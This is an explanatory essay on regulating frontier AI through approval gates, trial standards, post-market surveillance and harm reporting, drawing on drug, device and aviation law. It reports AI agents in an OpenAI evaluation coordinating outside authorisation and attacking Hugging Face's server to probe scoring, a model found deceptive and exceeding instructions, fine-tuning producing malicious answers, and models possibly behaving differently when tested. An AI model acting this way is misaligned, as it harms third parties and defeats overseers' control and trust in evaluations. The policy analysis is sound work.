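# Regulating frontier AI like drugs, medical devices and aircraft

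## What the four tools are and why sellers' incentives call for them

Approval regulation bars a company from selling a product until a public authority has judged the required test evidence and approved the product. Governments apply it to medicines, riskier medical devices and aircraft designs. Over the past century they have added three more tools: trials run to a set standard, surveillance after a product goes on sale, and compulsory reports of harm. A growing number of people, including some in the AI industry, want governments to apply the same four tools to the most capable AI models.

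Such tools are needed because of the seller's position. A drug company knows more about its new pill than any doctor or patient does. It earns nothing from the pill until sales begin, and its patent (normally twenty years from filing) keeps running during testing, so every month of testing is a month of protected sales lost. If the pill injures a patient, the company pays only if somebody traces the harm to the pill, proves it in court and collects.

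An invented example shows how far this can pull a seller's interest away from everyone else's, even if the seller is neither wicked nor careless. Suppose selling a year early is worth $100 million to the company, and there is a 5% chance the product does $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million. If victims recover only a tenth of their losses, the company expects to pay $50 million and comes out $50 million ahead by selling now. For society as a whole, selling early does more expected harm than good unless buyers gain more than $400 million from having the product sooner.

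Reputation does give sellers a reason to make their products safe, because customers leave a company whose products harm them. This incentive is strongest when harm is quick and easy to trace. It is much weaker when the harm is a heart attack three years later in a patient who might have had one anyway, or when it falls on people who never bought the product.

### One drug, from the laboratory to withdrawal

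In the United States, the company that seeks approval for a new pill for high blood pressure and pays for its trials is called the sponsor. It starts with laboratory and animal tests, then sends the results and a trial plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal drug regulator. The sponsor may give the pill to people if the FDA does not object within 30 days and an ethics board agrees. A stage like this, where work must stop until permission comes, is called a gate.

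Human trials usually run in three phases. In phase 1, some 20 to 100 people, mostly healthy volunteers, take the pill so that researchers can find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 involves up to a few hundred patients and gives a first idea of whether the pill works. Phase 3 involves several hundred to a few thousand patients. Researchers typically assign them at random to the new pill or to a dummy or older treatment, so that a difference between the groups can be attributed to the pill. The sponsor must also name the endpoint before the trial begins. The endpoint is the outcome used to judge the trial, such as the fall in blood pressure after twelve weeks. Without this rule, the sponsor could measure fifty things and report the one that came out well. "Trials to a set standard" means trials that follow rules of this kind.

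The sponsor next applies for approval to sell the drug. FDA staff review the data, often rerunning the analysis themselves, and decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated use. The agency aims to finish a standard review in ten months and a priority review in six, counted from 60 days after submission if the compound is wholly new. It then either approves the drug with an agreed label or sends the sponsor a letter listing what is wrong.

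Drugs still need monitoring after approval, mainly because trials are too small to detect rare harms reliably. Suppose the pill destroys the liver of one user in 10,000. The chance of even one case among 3,000 trial patients taking it is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 26%, but a million customers would have about a hundred cases. So the FDA can order further studies after a drug goes on sale, and it searches insurance claims and health records for unexpected patterns. Such systematic study is called post-market surveillance, which is active when the authority searches usage data and passive when it waits for reports.

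The remaining tool is the adverse-event report, a notice to the authority that harm occurred during use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. American manufacturers must report a serious and unexpected reaction within 15 days of learning about it, while doctors and patients may report if they choose. The rules deliberately don't require proof of cause, because a doctor who sees one patient with liver failure can't know what caused it, but an agency with eighty such reports can start looking for a cause.

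If the pattern holds up, the FDA can require a warning, restrict who may have the pill, or ask the company to take it off the market. Companies usually comply because the agency can revoke the approval. The four tools depend on each other. Reviewers would have little evidence worth judging without trial standards, and the FDA would have much less power to act on reports of harm if it couldn't revoke an approval.

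### What approval is not

People use "approval" loosely for several weaker or simply different arrangements, most commonly registration. A company that registers must file certain information, and the authority checks that the filing is complete without judging the quality of what is being registered. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, could not sell shares to the public until its registration took effect. Yet the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has approved the shares or vouched for the prospectus, and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

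A licence is granted to a firm or person. An airline, for example, needs a certificate to operate, separate from the certificate for the design of the aircraft it flies. Voluntary certification is a seal that a seller can choose to seek. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes close to this. According to Libnanews' *AI*, the European Commission presents the code as a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet their legal duties, which are compulsory.

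Under liability, a seller can release a product but must pay afterwards for any harm it causes. The advantages are that this costs nothing when products are harmless and officials don't have to predict anything. Liability fails when causes are hard to prove or when the company doesn't own enough to pay for the damage.

### Two disasters behind the American rules

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug already used as tablets and powder. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting solvent that can cause kidney failure. The company checked the product's flavour, look and smell, but it didn't test whether the product was poisonous, and no law required it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the stock only because it was mislabelled. The company had called it an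 "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none.

Congress responded in 1938 with a law requiring sponsors to show the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The law's weakness was that a sponsor could start selling by default if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days, a period the agency could extend.

Thalidomide, a sedative that the German company Grünenthal launched in 1957, tested that law. West Germany had no national approval rule for medicines at the time. Doctors in dozens of countries gave thalidomide to pregnant women for nausea, and around 10,000 children were born with severe malformations, typically of the arms and legs. Grünenthal withdrew the drug in West Germany in November 1961 and agreed in 1970, during a criminal trial, to pay 100 million marks in compensation.

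The drug did not reach the US market in those years, and the FDA first approved it in 1998, for a complication of leprosy. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who received the application in 1960, kept finding the safety data inadequate, which restarted the review period each time. When a British doctor reported nerve damage in long-term users, she asked for evidence of safety in pregnancy too. She had no study showing birth defects, but she could keep the drug off the market while the sponsor's evidence was poor. Meanwhile, the sponsor had given samples to more than 1,000 American doctors as "investigational" pills, which it could do without anyone's permission.

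The amendments that Congress passed in 1962 closed both holes. Sponsors now needed an explicit yes to sell, and the FDA gained control over human trials. Companies also had to pass on reports of adverse reactions and to prove by well-controlled studies that a drug worked. (Thalidomide did work as a sedative, so that last requirement would not have stopped it.)

### Frontier models and the money behind them

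A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, and a developer is the company that trains and releases it. The best-known developers include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Their models write text and code, and increasingly they run as agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Agents can harm outsiders. Financial Express' *‘Same as pharma’* reports that earlier in 2026, a group of agents working on a task for OpenAI broke into a server of Hugging Face, another AI company.

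The developers' revenue is large and rising fast. Anthropic reported in its share filing that it took in $33.24 billion in the nine months to 30 September 2026, against $4.59 billion in all of 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. The filing also listed about $895 billion in commitments to buy or lease, nearly all of it for computing. Most of the $104 billion net loss for those nine months came from revaluing notes that convert into shares, so it is a poor measure of how the business is doing. The operating loss for the third quarter was $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion, according to company figures reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

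OpenAI's numbers are less certain because the company has not published them. An unnamed source put its third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, and OpenAI declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, which also warns that the two companies have counted revenue differently. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the same quarter, also unconfirmed. At the end of November, OpenAI's annualised revenue (its current pace of sales projected over twelve months) was reportedly $50 billion, nearly 20% below its internal target. The Wall Street Journal's sources largely blamed the weak debut of its latest model, GPT-6.2. Reuters could not verify the Journal's report, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*.

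Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports the most telling figure for the design of a gate: more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. Even a priority drug review would take longer than six months. The figure overstates the revenue developers would lose under an industry-wide gate, since customers could keep paying for the previous model while every rival waited in the same queue, but it is a much better guide to what a developer risks by waiting alone. Anthropic acknowledged that risk in its filing, Yeni Safak also reported, warning that its precautions might let less careful rivals improve their models faster. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

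He also pointed out that Anthropic had $131 billion in hand. The pressure on this developer to release early therefore comes from rivals and investors, not from a shortage of cash. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reported that some investors cut their valuation of the company from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week after it disclosed some of its finances.

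Developers do sometimes hold back. Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* reports that OpenAI put off releasing a model in the autumn after tests found it deceptive and prone to exceed its instructions. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which legally obliges it to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects. These checks are real, but they all operate inside the company. Much as a drug company did in 1937, Anthropic decides for itself whether its product is safe enough to release. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company told investors it regularly makes such judgement calls and cannot guarantee that it gets them right.

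### Hinton's proposal

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI and who left Google in 2023, wants to take that judgement away from the developers. In a Guardian interview published on 3 November 2026, he called for an agency like the FDA, to which companies would have to give "very good statistical evidence" that a model "does more good than harm before it is released". Tom's Guide quotes the passage in *'We would have been better off never developing it'*. Hinton said thalidomide had shown that "releasing and then suing them isn't the right way to do it".

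The comparison fits West Germany, where the drug went on sale and compensation came thirteen years later. The American case supports Hinton's argument better, because a reviewer with the power to withhold permission kept the drug off the market. It also shows how much can depend on one stubborn official and a default rule, which is why the details of the proposal matter. Researchers have worked out designs for such a regulator and legislators have drafted bills, but Hinton's few sentences are enough to show what any designer has to decide.

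A rule can cover a drug as a fixed molecule for a stated use, but a model may answer questions in a chat window one month and operate a company's computers the next, and its developer can update it in between. Libnanews sensibly points out that, for a test to be useful, testers have to record which version they examined and under what conditions, since a model that only writes text cannot do what an agent can.

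In a podcast some weeks before the interview, Hinton spoke of convincing a regulator, which Entrepreneur took to mean proving that the product is safe. "More good than harm" is a different standard. A cancer drug with terrible side effects can meet it, and so might a model that helps millions of people and a few criminals. The standard also requires someone to add up the good and harm done by a product with no single purpose, whereas a blood-pressure pill is meant to change one measurement.

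Hinton is fairly clear that the companies would run the tests and supply the evidence, as drug sponsors do. That leaves the party with the most to gain in charge of the experiments. He told the podcast that getting a drug past the FDA takes about a billion dollars of work. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in that much in under six days, so the expense would matter far less than the delay for the largest developers, though it could be prohibitive for a small one.

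He is quoted as naming only "an independent authority" as the decision-maker. Tom's Guide took this to be a US federal agency, while Libnanews describes an international body. The difference matters because a national agency can bar sales in its own country but has no direct control over a model that a foreign developer releases elsewhere.

The quoted passage doesn't cover what should happen after release. Drug regulators learned to keep monitoring drugs after approval because trials miss rare harms, and testing can miss even more when a model keeps changing and people keep finding new uses for it. Anthropic warned investors that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A regulator would need a way to find out within months that it had been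 wrong to approve a model, and the power to withdraw the approval.

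## Deciding what needs permission and at which stage

An approval rule has to define what needs permission and when the company must ask for it. Drug law does both quite neatly. A sponsor needs permission before it first gives a new molecule to people, and again before it sells that molecule for a stated use. The molecule stays the same from the first trial to the last sale, so every trial result and report of harm is evidence about that molecule.

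Frontier models are not fixed products in this way. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, list an identifiable product among the conditions that let drug approval work, and they doubt that frontier AI meets it yet. The FDA can pool the experiences of thousands of people with the same hip implant because the implants are alike. A regulator who learns that one version of a model is dangerous must first work out which related versions share the fault.

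### What exactly is the product?

The obvious thing to approve is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, stored in a file. Weights are in one way easier to identify than a drug, because anyone with the file can compute a short fingerprint that changes if even one number does. But the product's behavior also depends on what the developer adds to the weights. The developer writes standing instructions for the model, adds filters that block some answers and connects tools such as a web browser. Often it also adds scaffolding, software that calls the model repeatedly and feeds the results back so that it can work through a long task. The same file can be used for a homework helper in one product and an agent with free access to a company's network in another.

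Developers and their customers also change the weights after release by fine-tuning, or further training on a fairly small set of examples. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On a set of questions the researchers had selected, none of them about code, the resulting model gave malicious answers about 20% of the time. A reviewer who treated the change as a coding update would have had no reason to test the model on such questions.

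A regulator can define an approved product too narrowly or too broadly. If every change creates a new product, a developer that updates its model weekly needs 52 approvals a year, and reviewers will soon be approving applications they haven't read. If approval covers whatever the developer sells under the same name, approval of a chatbot in January also covers an agent in June that no reviewer has seen.

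Drug approvals don't fully limit use either, since American doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug for other purposes. But the drug must still be prescribed by someone who is trained and could lose their licence, whereas people can put a chatbot to a new use without asking anyone. Carpenter and Ezell stress how much drug regulation relies on prescribers, backed by the courts, to govern use after approval.

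### How device law deals with change

Medical devices change far more often than drugs, so American device law has needed rules for when a new version requires a new review. Since 1976, it has sorted devices into three classes by risk. The riskiest, such as replacement heart valves, need premarket approval, for which the company must supply its own evidence that the device is safe and effective. Most moderate-risk devices go through a less demanding review called 510(k), after a section of the law. The company picks a device already legally on sale, called a predicate, and shows that its new device is "substantially equivalent". The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It may use different technology if this raises no different questions of safety and the device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. The FDA clears about 3,000 devices a year this way.

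Clearing a medical device through the FDA's 510(k) route takes much less work than premarket approval. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court put the average review at 20 hours for 510(k) clearance and 1,200 hours for premarket approval. A similar route looks attractive for frontier models because their developers release new versions every few months. A regulator could compare each version with the previous one and concentrate on the differences.

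The trouble with clearing a device by comparing it with an earlier one is that the earlier one may have been cleared the same way. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, began selling a metal-on-metal hip implant in the United States in 2005 after a 510(k) clearance that required no clinical trial. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced the comparisons behind that clearance back through 95 devices over more than five decades. Some of those devices had left the market because they failed too often. By the time DePuy recalled the implant in 2010, surgeons had put in about 93,000 worldwide. Roughly one in eight needed replacing within five years.

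Recall counts are harder to interpret than the hip implant case. *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA had put in its most serious category. Devices cleared through 510(k) made up 71% of them and devices with premarket approval 19%, but far more devices take the 510(k) route in the first place. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin and colleagues, 2021) compared rates instead and found that companies had recalled about 11% of cleared devices and 27% of approved ones. This doesn't show that clearance is the safer route, since approved devices are riskier to begin with. The hip implant is better evidence for thinking about frontier models because it shows how comparison with an earlier device can fail when a series of small-looking changes takes the product far from anything that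 anyone has tested.

AI-enabled medical devices already rely on such chains of predicates. Well over nine in ten of those on the FDA's public list came through 510(k). Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023), in *FDA-cleared Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-based Medical Devices*, mapped the predicates of AI devices cleared from 2019 to 2021. Over a third had an immediate predicate without AI, and in radiology the AI's task often changed along the chain. The researchers found few recalls that might have involved the AI component, though many of the devices had been on sale for only a year or two.

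The drift could be quick for frontier models. Suppose a regulator treats a new version as equivalent if it scores no more than 10% higher than its predecessor on a test of hacking skill. After twelve such versions, the score could be about 3.1 times the original (1.1¹²) without the developer ever needing a full review. The same-use requirement wouldn't stop this, because "general assistant" describes every version.

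Device law handles updates better, because it lets a company get planned changes authorized in advance. Ordinarily a company must seek a new clearance when a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and the company initially makes that judgement itself. This works badly for software that its maker retrains every few months, so in December 2022 Congress let companies submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. Under FDA guidance from 2024, the plan should describe the changes the company intends to make, explain how it will make and test each one, and assess the risks.

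For example, the maker of software that marks possible tumours on chest scans might plan to retrain it each quarter on scans from new hospitals. The plan could bar any new version that finds fewer than 92% of the tumours in a locked set of test scans, or that does noticeably worse on one brand of scanner. If a version passes, the company can ship it without asking the FDA again. To guard against drift, Congress also requires that when another device cites this software as its predicate, it must be compared with the version that the FDA reviewed, before any changes under the plan.

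A frontier developer could use such a plan for patches that block a new way around the safety filters or make the model cheaper to run. It would have to rerun a broad set of dangerous-capability tests each time, because a narrow coding update to GPT-4o changed its behaviour well beyond coding. New tools, or permission to work unsupervised for longer, should fall outside the plan, because the original tests and safeguards were designed for a model without them. The regulator should also compare every version with the last one it reviewed in full.

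### Where researchers would put the gate

Proposals for regulating frontier AI differ mainly over when the danger begins. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) puts the main approval stage just before a developer makes a model widely available to businesses and consumers. The institute, a British research body, chose that point because a fault in a general-purpose model can spread after release into every product that other companies build on it. For high-risk uses, it also wants the agency that already oversees the field to approve the finished application. A hospital system built on an approved model, for example, would still need the medical regulator's approval.

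Tests good enough to support a pass mark didn't exist in 2023. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts this and suggests that approval should at first depend on disclosure and exploratory testing, with firm thresholds added as the regulator learns. This is a sensible way to begin, but it means that for the first few years "approval" could amount to little more than checking that a developer has filed the right documents.

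The AI Now Institute, an American research group, is more sceptical about approving models at all. Its *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that FDA-style review works best for applications, where people can say what a product is for and test whether it works. For example, an agency can check whether a hiring tool picks good employees, and so weigh its benefits against its harms. Reviewing the underlying model would require someone to list the possible harms in advance, which the group calls a potentially intractable problem. It suggests looking instead at how financial regulators handle risks to the whole banking system. At a minimum, it would require developers to document their models and training data for the people who review applications.

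This argument is strong for hiring tools but weak for general agents. When a developer sells an agent that will attempt almost any task on a computer, the model is more or less the application, and no existing agency oversees such a wide range of tasks. Medical and employment regulators also wouldn't review a criminal's use of a chatbot to plan an attack.

Both institutes place approval at or after release. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, think that may be too late. The options they consider include a licence to deploy a frontier model widely and possibly another to develop one. Thieves can steal a model before release, and staff and paid testers often use it beforehand. A developer may never release a model, and instead use it to design products to sell. Anderljung and colleagues point out that American law already controls some dangerous research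 in this way. An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may test it, and most people who hold certain pathogens and toxins must register with the government and admit inspectors.

The paper's 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, established companies that might favour a licence newcomers would struggle to get. But the paper suggests subsidies for smaller firms and reserves licensing for cases where evidence points to large-scale danger and weaker rules look inadequate. In 2023 its authors thought licensing the models of the day could impose an excessive burden.

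*Certified Safe* (2024) turns the idea of early permission into a full procedure, modelled mostly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs. A developer first reports how much computing it plans to use, and must apply for authorisation to train if the amount is above a threshold. In the application, the developer describes the design, the training data, the planned safety measures and the security of the data centres. It also predicts how well the model will perform at several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. If a checkpoint is more capable than predicted, the developer has to revise its forecast and may have to tighten security. The regulator can pause the training in extreme cases.

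During training, the regulator and developer agree on requirements and on the experiments that will show whether the finished model meets them. The regulator repeats a sample of those experiments itself and, under the proposal, should consider not telling the developer which ones. If the model passes, the regulator issues a "deployment card" stating the conditions under which the developer may use the model, and any other deployment is illegal. The developer must notify the regulator of later fine-tuning that fixes safety problems, and the regulator may ask for some tests to be repeated while the model is on sale.

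*Certified Safe* names only the model as the regulated product, not the systems built on it, but in practice its deployment card covers much of the system too. A model for trusted employees may face fewer requirements than one for the public, and a developer whose model fails a test may narrow the planned use instead of changing the model. Such a card is probably the closest thing a frontier model can have to a drug's stated use.

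Permission before training is hard to enforce. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a company can hardly market a drug in secret, since insurers won't pay for it, whereas a developer can train a model without announcing it. Very large training runs do need data centres, whose owners may notice them. That check weakens if cheaper methods let many small laboratories build comparable models, or if the work moves abroad. Regulators still have a reason to step in early, because an abandoned model is worth stealing, whereas an abandoned drug poses little danger.

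Carpenter and Ezell rank enforcement as one of the two greatest obstacles to an FDA for AI, alongside the lack of established measures of catastrophic risk, but they don't say that such an agency can't work. The American drug law of 1906 only let officials inspect products and remove them after sale, and today's system took most of a century to develop from that law.

### Which models should have to apply?

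*Certified Safe* sets the threshold for needing permission at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations during training, a figure taken from a since-revoked 2023 US executive order. A common rule of thumb estimates this number as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Suppose a developer plans to train a model called Larch, with 500 billion weights, on 40 trillion tokens. Training would take 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so Larch would need permission.

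The developer knows this figure before training starts, and outsiders can check it roughly against the chips and electricity involved. But it measures only the computation used in training, and better methods let developers build equally capable models with less. *Certified Safe* mentions that the best model of 2021 had 280 billion weights and that a model with 7 billion beat it two years later. Larch's developer could also train a small model on Larch's answers. If that model had perhaps 20 billion weights and trained on 10 trillion tokens, it would take 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of what Larch took, and it may keep a good deal of Larch's skill. The schematic would let the regulator call in models below the threshold if they have unusual features, but this helps only if the regulator hears about them.

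Fine-tuning falls below such thresholds even more easily. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest treating a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation. For Larch, that would be 4 × 10²⁵ operations. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, which was enough to turn GPT-4o malicious, uses a tiny fraction of that.

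Some laws also take the developer's size into account. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires disclosure rather than approval, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers that cross 10²⁶ operations and take in more than $500 million a year. The revenue threshold spares start-ups, and accountants can verify it. The Ada Lovelace Institute likewise suggests lighter requirements for smaller companies with few users. Company size is a reasonable basis for disclosure rules, but it makes little sense as a trigger for safety approval, because a developer's revenue has no bearing on what its agent can break into. The institute also suggests other measures, such as how many people use a model and how many products depend on it. These are more relevant to the damage a fault could do, but nobody knows them until after release.

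Measured capability comes closest to what a regulator cares about. For example, a rule could require permission once a model can find and exploit flaws in well-defended networks, however it acquired the skill. But testers can measure capability only once there is a model to test, and the score depends on how hard they try. A developer that can avoid a review by scoring low has a reason not to try very hard. Carpenter and Ezell also relay a concern that training might teach models to behave well in tests and differently in use.

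Regulators should probably use computation to decide who must report and run tests, and capability to decide who must wait for permission. Anderljung and colleagues leave room for something like this. They define frontier models by the dangerous things the models could do, suggest heavy computation as an initial way to identify them, and expect regulators to refine the definition as evidence comes in.

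### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was evaluating its agents' hacking skills. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, whose website hosts models and data for other developers. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

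This happened before any release, so the main gate in the Ada Lovelace Institute's plan would not have applied. OpenAI could have run the same test with the same result and applied for approval afterwards. A release gate might make such accidents more common, since developers would need to run more tests of dangerous skills to support their requests for approval. Reviewing AI applications, as AI Now Institute prefers, would also have missed it, because OpenAI wasn't selling an application and Hugging Face wasn't the customer.

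A licence to develop would have covered OpenAI in July, but whether it would have helped depends on its conditions. Anderljung and colleagues mention security against theft, registers of incidents and a risk assessment before training. Security against theft is designed to keep intruders away from the model, whereas OpenAI's problem was agents getting out. *Certified Safe* comes closest to addressing that problem. It would have the regulator verify safety measures before training starts, and it says developers should run risky experiments in a protected environment. But OpenAI's agents were already supposed to be isolated, so a written promise of isolation would have changed nothing.

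Drug law has dealt with this problem since the 1960s. A clinical trial produces evidence about a drug and is also the first time the drug can hurt someone, so the sponsor needs permission to run the trial, long before it can seek permission to sell the drug. The volunteers, unlike Hugging Face, have agreed to take part, and the FDA can halt the trial at any point if they face an unreasonable risk.

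The equivalent moment for an AI model is when a developer first gives it tools that might reach somebody else's computers. Developers do this constantly, with many models and many half-trained copies, so a 30-day wait before every experiment would be unreasonable. Under drug law, a sponsor opens one application for a drug and can add new trials to it without waiting another 30 days each time. A developer could similarly seek permission for a programme of tests, with limits on the number of agents, their tools and the networks they can access.

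Permission of this sort can still fail. In 2006 the British regulator authorised the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody meant for leukaemia and arthritis. Six healthy men received it about ten minutes apart, at a dose 500 times smaller than one that had seemed safe in animals. All six survived, but needed intensive care for organ failure. European guidance now recommends dosing one person first and waiting. A comparable rule would have required OpenAI to start with one agent, then perhaps ten, and to stop as soon as any of them opened a channel to another. That might well have ended the test before hundreds of agents joined in. A regulator would have been less likely to spot the hole in OpenAI's isolation by reading a plan. It would have needed its own staff to test the isolation by trying to break out.

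### One model through three gates

Larch's developer would face its first gate before training. The regulator has no model to examine yet, so it judges whether the company can keep thieves out of its data centres and forecast what the model will be able to do. Suppose the developer predicts that Larch will solve between 30% and 45% of a set of hacking tasks by the halfway checkpoint, and it solves 60%. People outside the company can tell that this is a surprise only because the developer made a forecast. The developer now has to raise its forecast for the finished model, and the regulator can insist on better security before training continues.

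Next, the company wants 1,000 copies of Larch to write software alongside its engineers. Most of the proposals don't treat this as a release, though *Certified Safe* counts it as a deployment that needs its own conditions. The developer today is in roughly the same position as drug companies before 1962, which could hand out "investigational" pills without anyone's permission. Under an internal-use gate, the company could begin with a single copy, cut off from the internet and from the code that controls the company's own security. It could then add copies and widen their access in agreed steps, as long as nothing strange appeared in the logs.

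At release, the developer asks for permission to sell Larch as a chatbot that can search the web but can't log in to anything. The regulator approves this, along with a plan for routine changes. A patch that makes Larch refuse more requests about explosives goes out the same day, once it passes the agreed tests. Three months later, the developer wants Larch to make purchases and manage email. This needs a fresh review even though the weights haven't changed, because an agent with access to a credit card and email can do harm that a chatbot can't.

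If the gates run one after another and take, say, 30 days before training, 30 before internal use and 60 before release, Larch loses 120 days. But the developer can file the training application while it is still preparing data, and the internal-use application before training ends. Only the 60 days before release would then add delay. Sixty days is still a third of six months, and models less than six months old brought in most of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter.

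If Larch's weights were published for anyone to download, however, users could remove the filters, connect the model to any tools they liked and fine-tune it themselves. A later order to withdraw the model would work only on people willing to obey it. A regulator should therefore judge a request to publish the weights on what Larch could do with its safeguards removed.

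## Setting a standard of proof that accounts for profit

At each of Larch's three gates, the regulator would have to decide from evidence that leaves some doubt. The party that bears the burden of proof loses when doubt remains, and in drug approval that party is the sponsor. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer for thalidomide, had no study linking the drug to birth defects, so if the burden had been hers, the FDA would have had to approve it.

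The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be for a regulator to approve a product. A false approval lets a harmful or useless product onto the market, and a false refusal keeps a beneficial one off it. With a given amount of evidence, making one of these mistakes rarer makes the other more common.

Suppose a regulator approves a drug if patients taking it do better than patients on a placebo by some margin. Some useless drugs will pass by luck. If the margin lets 5% of useless drugs through, a large enough trial can limit refusals to 20% of the drugs that work. With the same number of patients, raising the margin until only 1% of useless drugs pass means refusing about 44% of good ones, and lowering that rate to 0.1% means refusing about 73% (assuming results follow a bell curve). With four times as many patients, the regulator could approve only 0.1% of useless drugs and refuse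 only about 3% of good ones, but somebody has to pay for the larger trial and wait for its results.

The usual 5% cut-off in statistics is surprisingly hard to justify. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (2014), the economist Aleksey Tetenov calculated that a regulator guarding against the worst case would choose 5% only if it treated a false approval as 19 times as bad as a false refusal. The ratio rises to 102 if bigger mistakes count for more than small ones.

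### What a bad product can earn

Tetenov's own justification for such tests, which he developed further in *An economic theory of statistical testing* (2016), starts from the company's decision to run a trial at all. Imagine a company that knows its product is useless. A trial costs c, and the company must spend the money before it sees any results. The product passes by luck with probability a, and approval earns the company v. On average, the company gains

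a × v − c

by trying. This is positive whenever a × v exceeds c, so a regulator who wants such companies to stay away must keep a at or below c/v.

If a trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $1 billion, a useless product's chance of passing must be no higher than 50/1,000, or 5%, to keep its owner from profiting on average. If the trial costs $10 million and approval is worth $10 billion, the limit is 0.1%. If a regulator kept the customary 5% in the second case, the owner of a useless product would gain an average of $490 million per attempt.

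A test set this way deters a company with a useless product from applying, while a company whose drug works has a much better chance of passing and still finds the trial worth paying for. Tetenov shows that a regulator who knows nothing about the mix of applicants can't improve on this in the worst case. Going below c/v would refuse more good products without keeping out any more bad ones. A regulator who is confident that there are plenty of good proposals should be a little more lenient than c/v, and accept some slightly bad products in return for more good ones. But bad ideas are very easy to come up with, so the pessimistic rule is a sensible place to start.

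*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) reaches the same limit and shows what happens when a regulator ignores it. In its example, a trial costs $10 million and passes 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, companies with useless drugs lose $5 million on average, so they don't apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, they gain $40 million on average, so they apply. With 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs are then useless, even though the trial and the cut-off haven't changed.

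Bates and colleagues also calculated what a company could expect to make by putting a placebo through $50 million of trials under three simplified versions of FDA practice:

| What the FDA requires | Chance a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in both of two trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
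| One trial with a stricter cut-off | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

The last row is looser than the FDA's normal practice, but the agency did approve the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial succeeded and another failed.

Tetenov's figures make drug regulation look stricter than it needs to be. In *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (2017), he divides the average cost of late-stage trials, $119.2 million, by an estimated $802 million in profit for an average approved drug, which gives a limit of 14.9%. For the best-selling tenth of drugs, the limit is 2.7%. The 14.9% limit is high largely because of the trial cost he uses. Bates and colleagues use $50 million because a bluffing company would run the smallest, cheapest trials it could. That lowers the limit for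 Tetenov's average drug to about 6%. I find the lower cost more convincing here because the rule exists to deter bluffers.

Frontier models are probably closer to the second invented case above than to the first. Ten billion dollars is less than two months of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. Revenue overstates v somewhat, since it isn't profit and a developer that fails a review can keep selling its previous model. Even so, v would have to be far smaller before 5% became a safe limit for a model that costs $10 million to test.

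A regulator can also raise c, by requiring a larger trial, instead of changing a. Or it can lower v by getting better at catching bad products after release, so that a company expects six months of sales from a false approval rather than ten years.

### Where the rule breaks down

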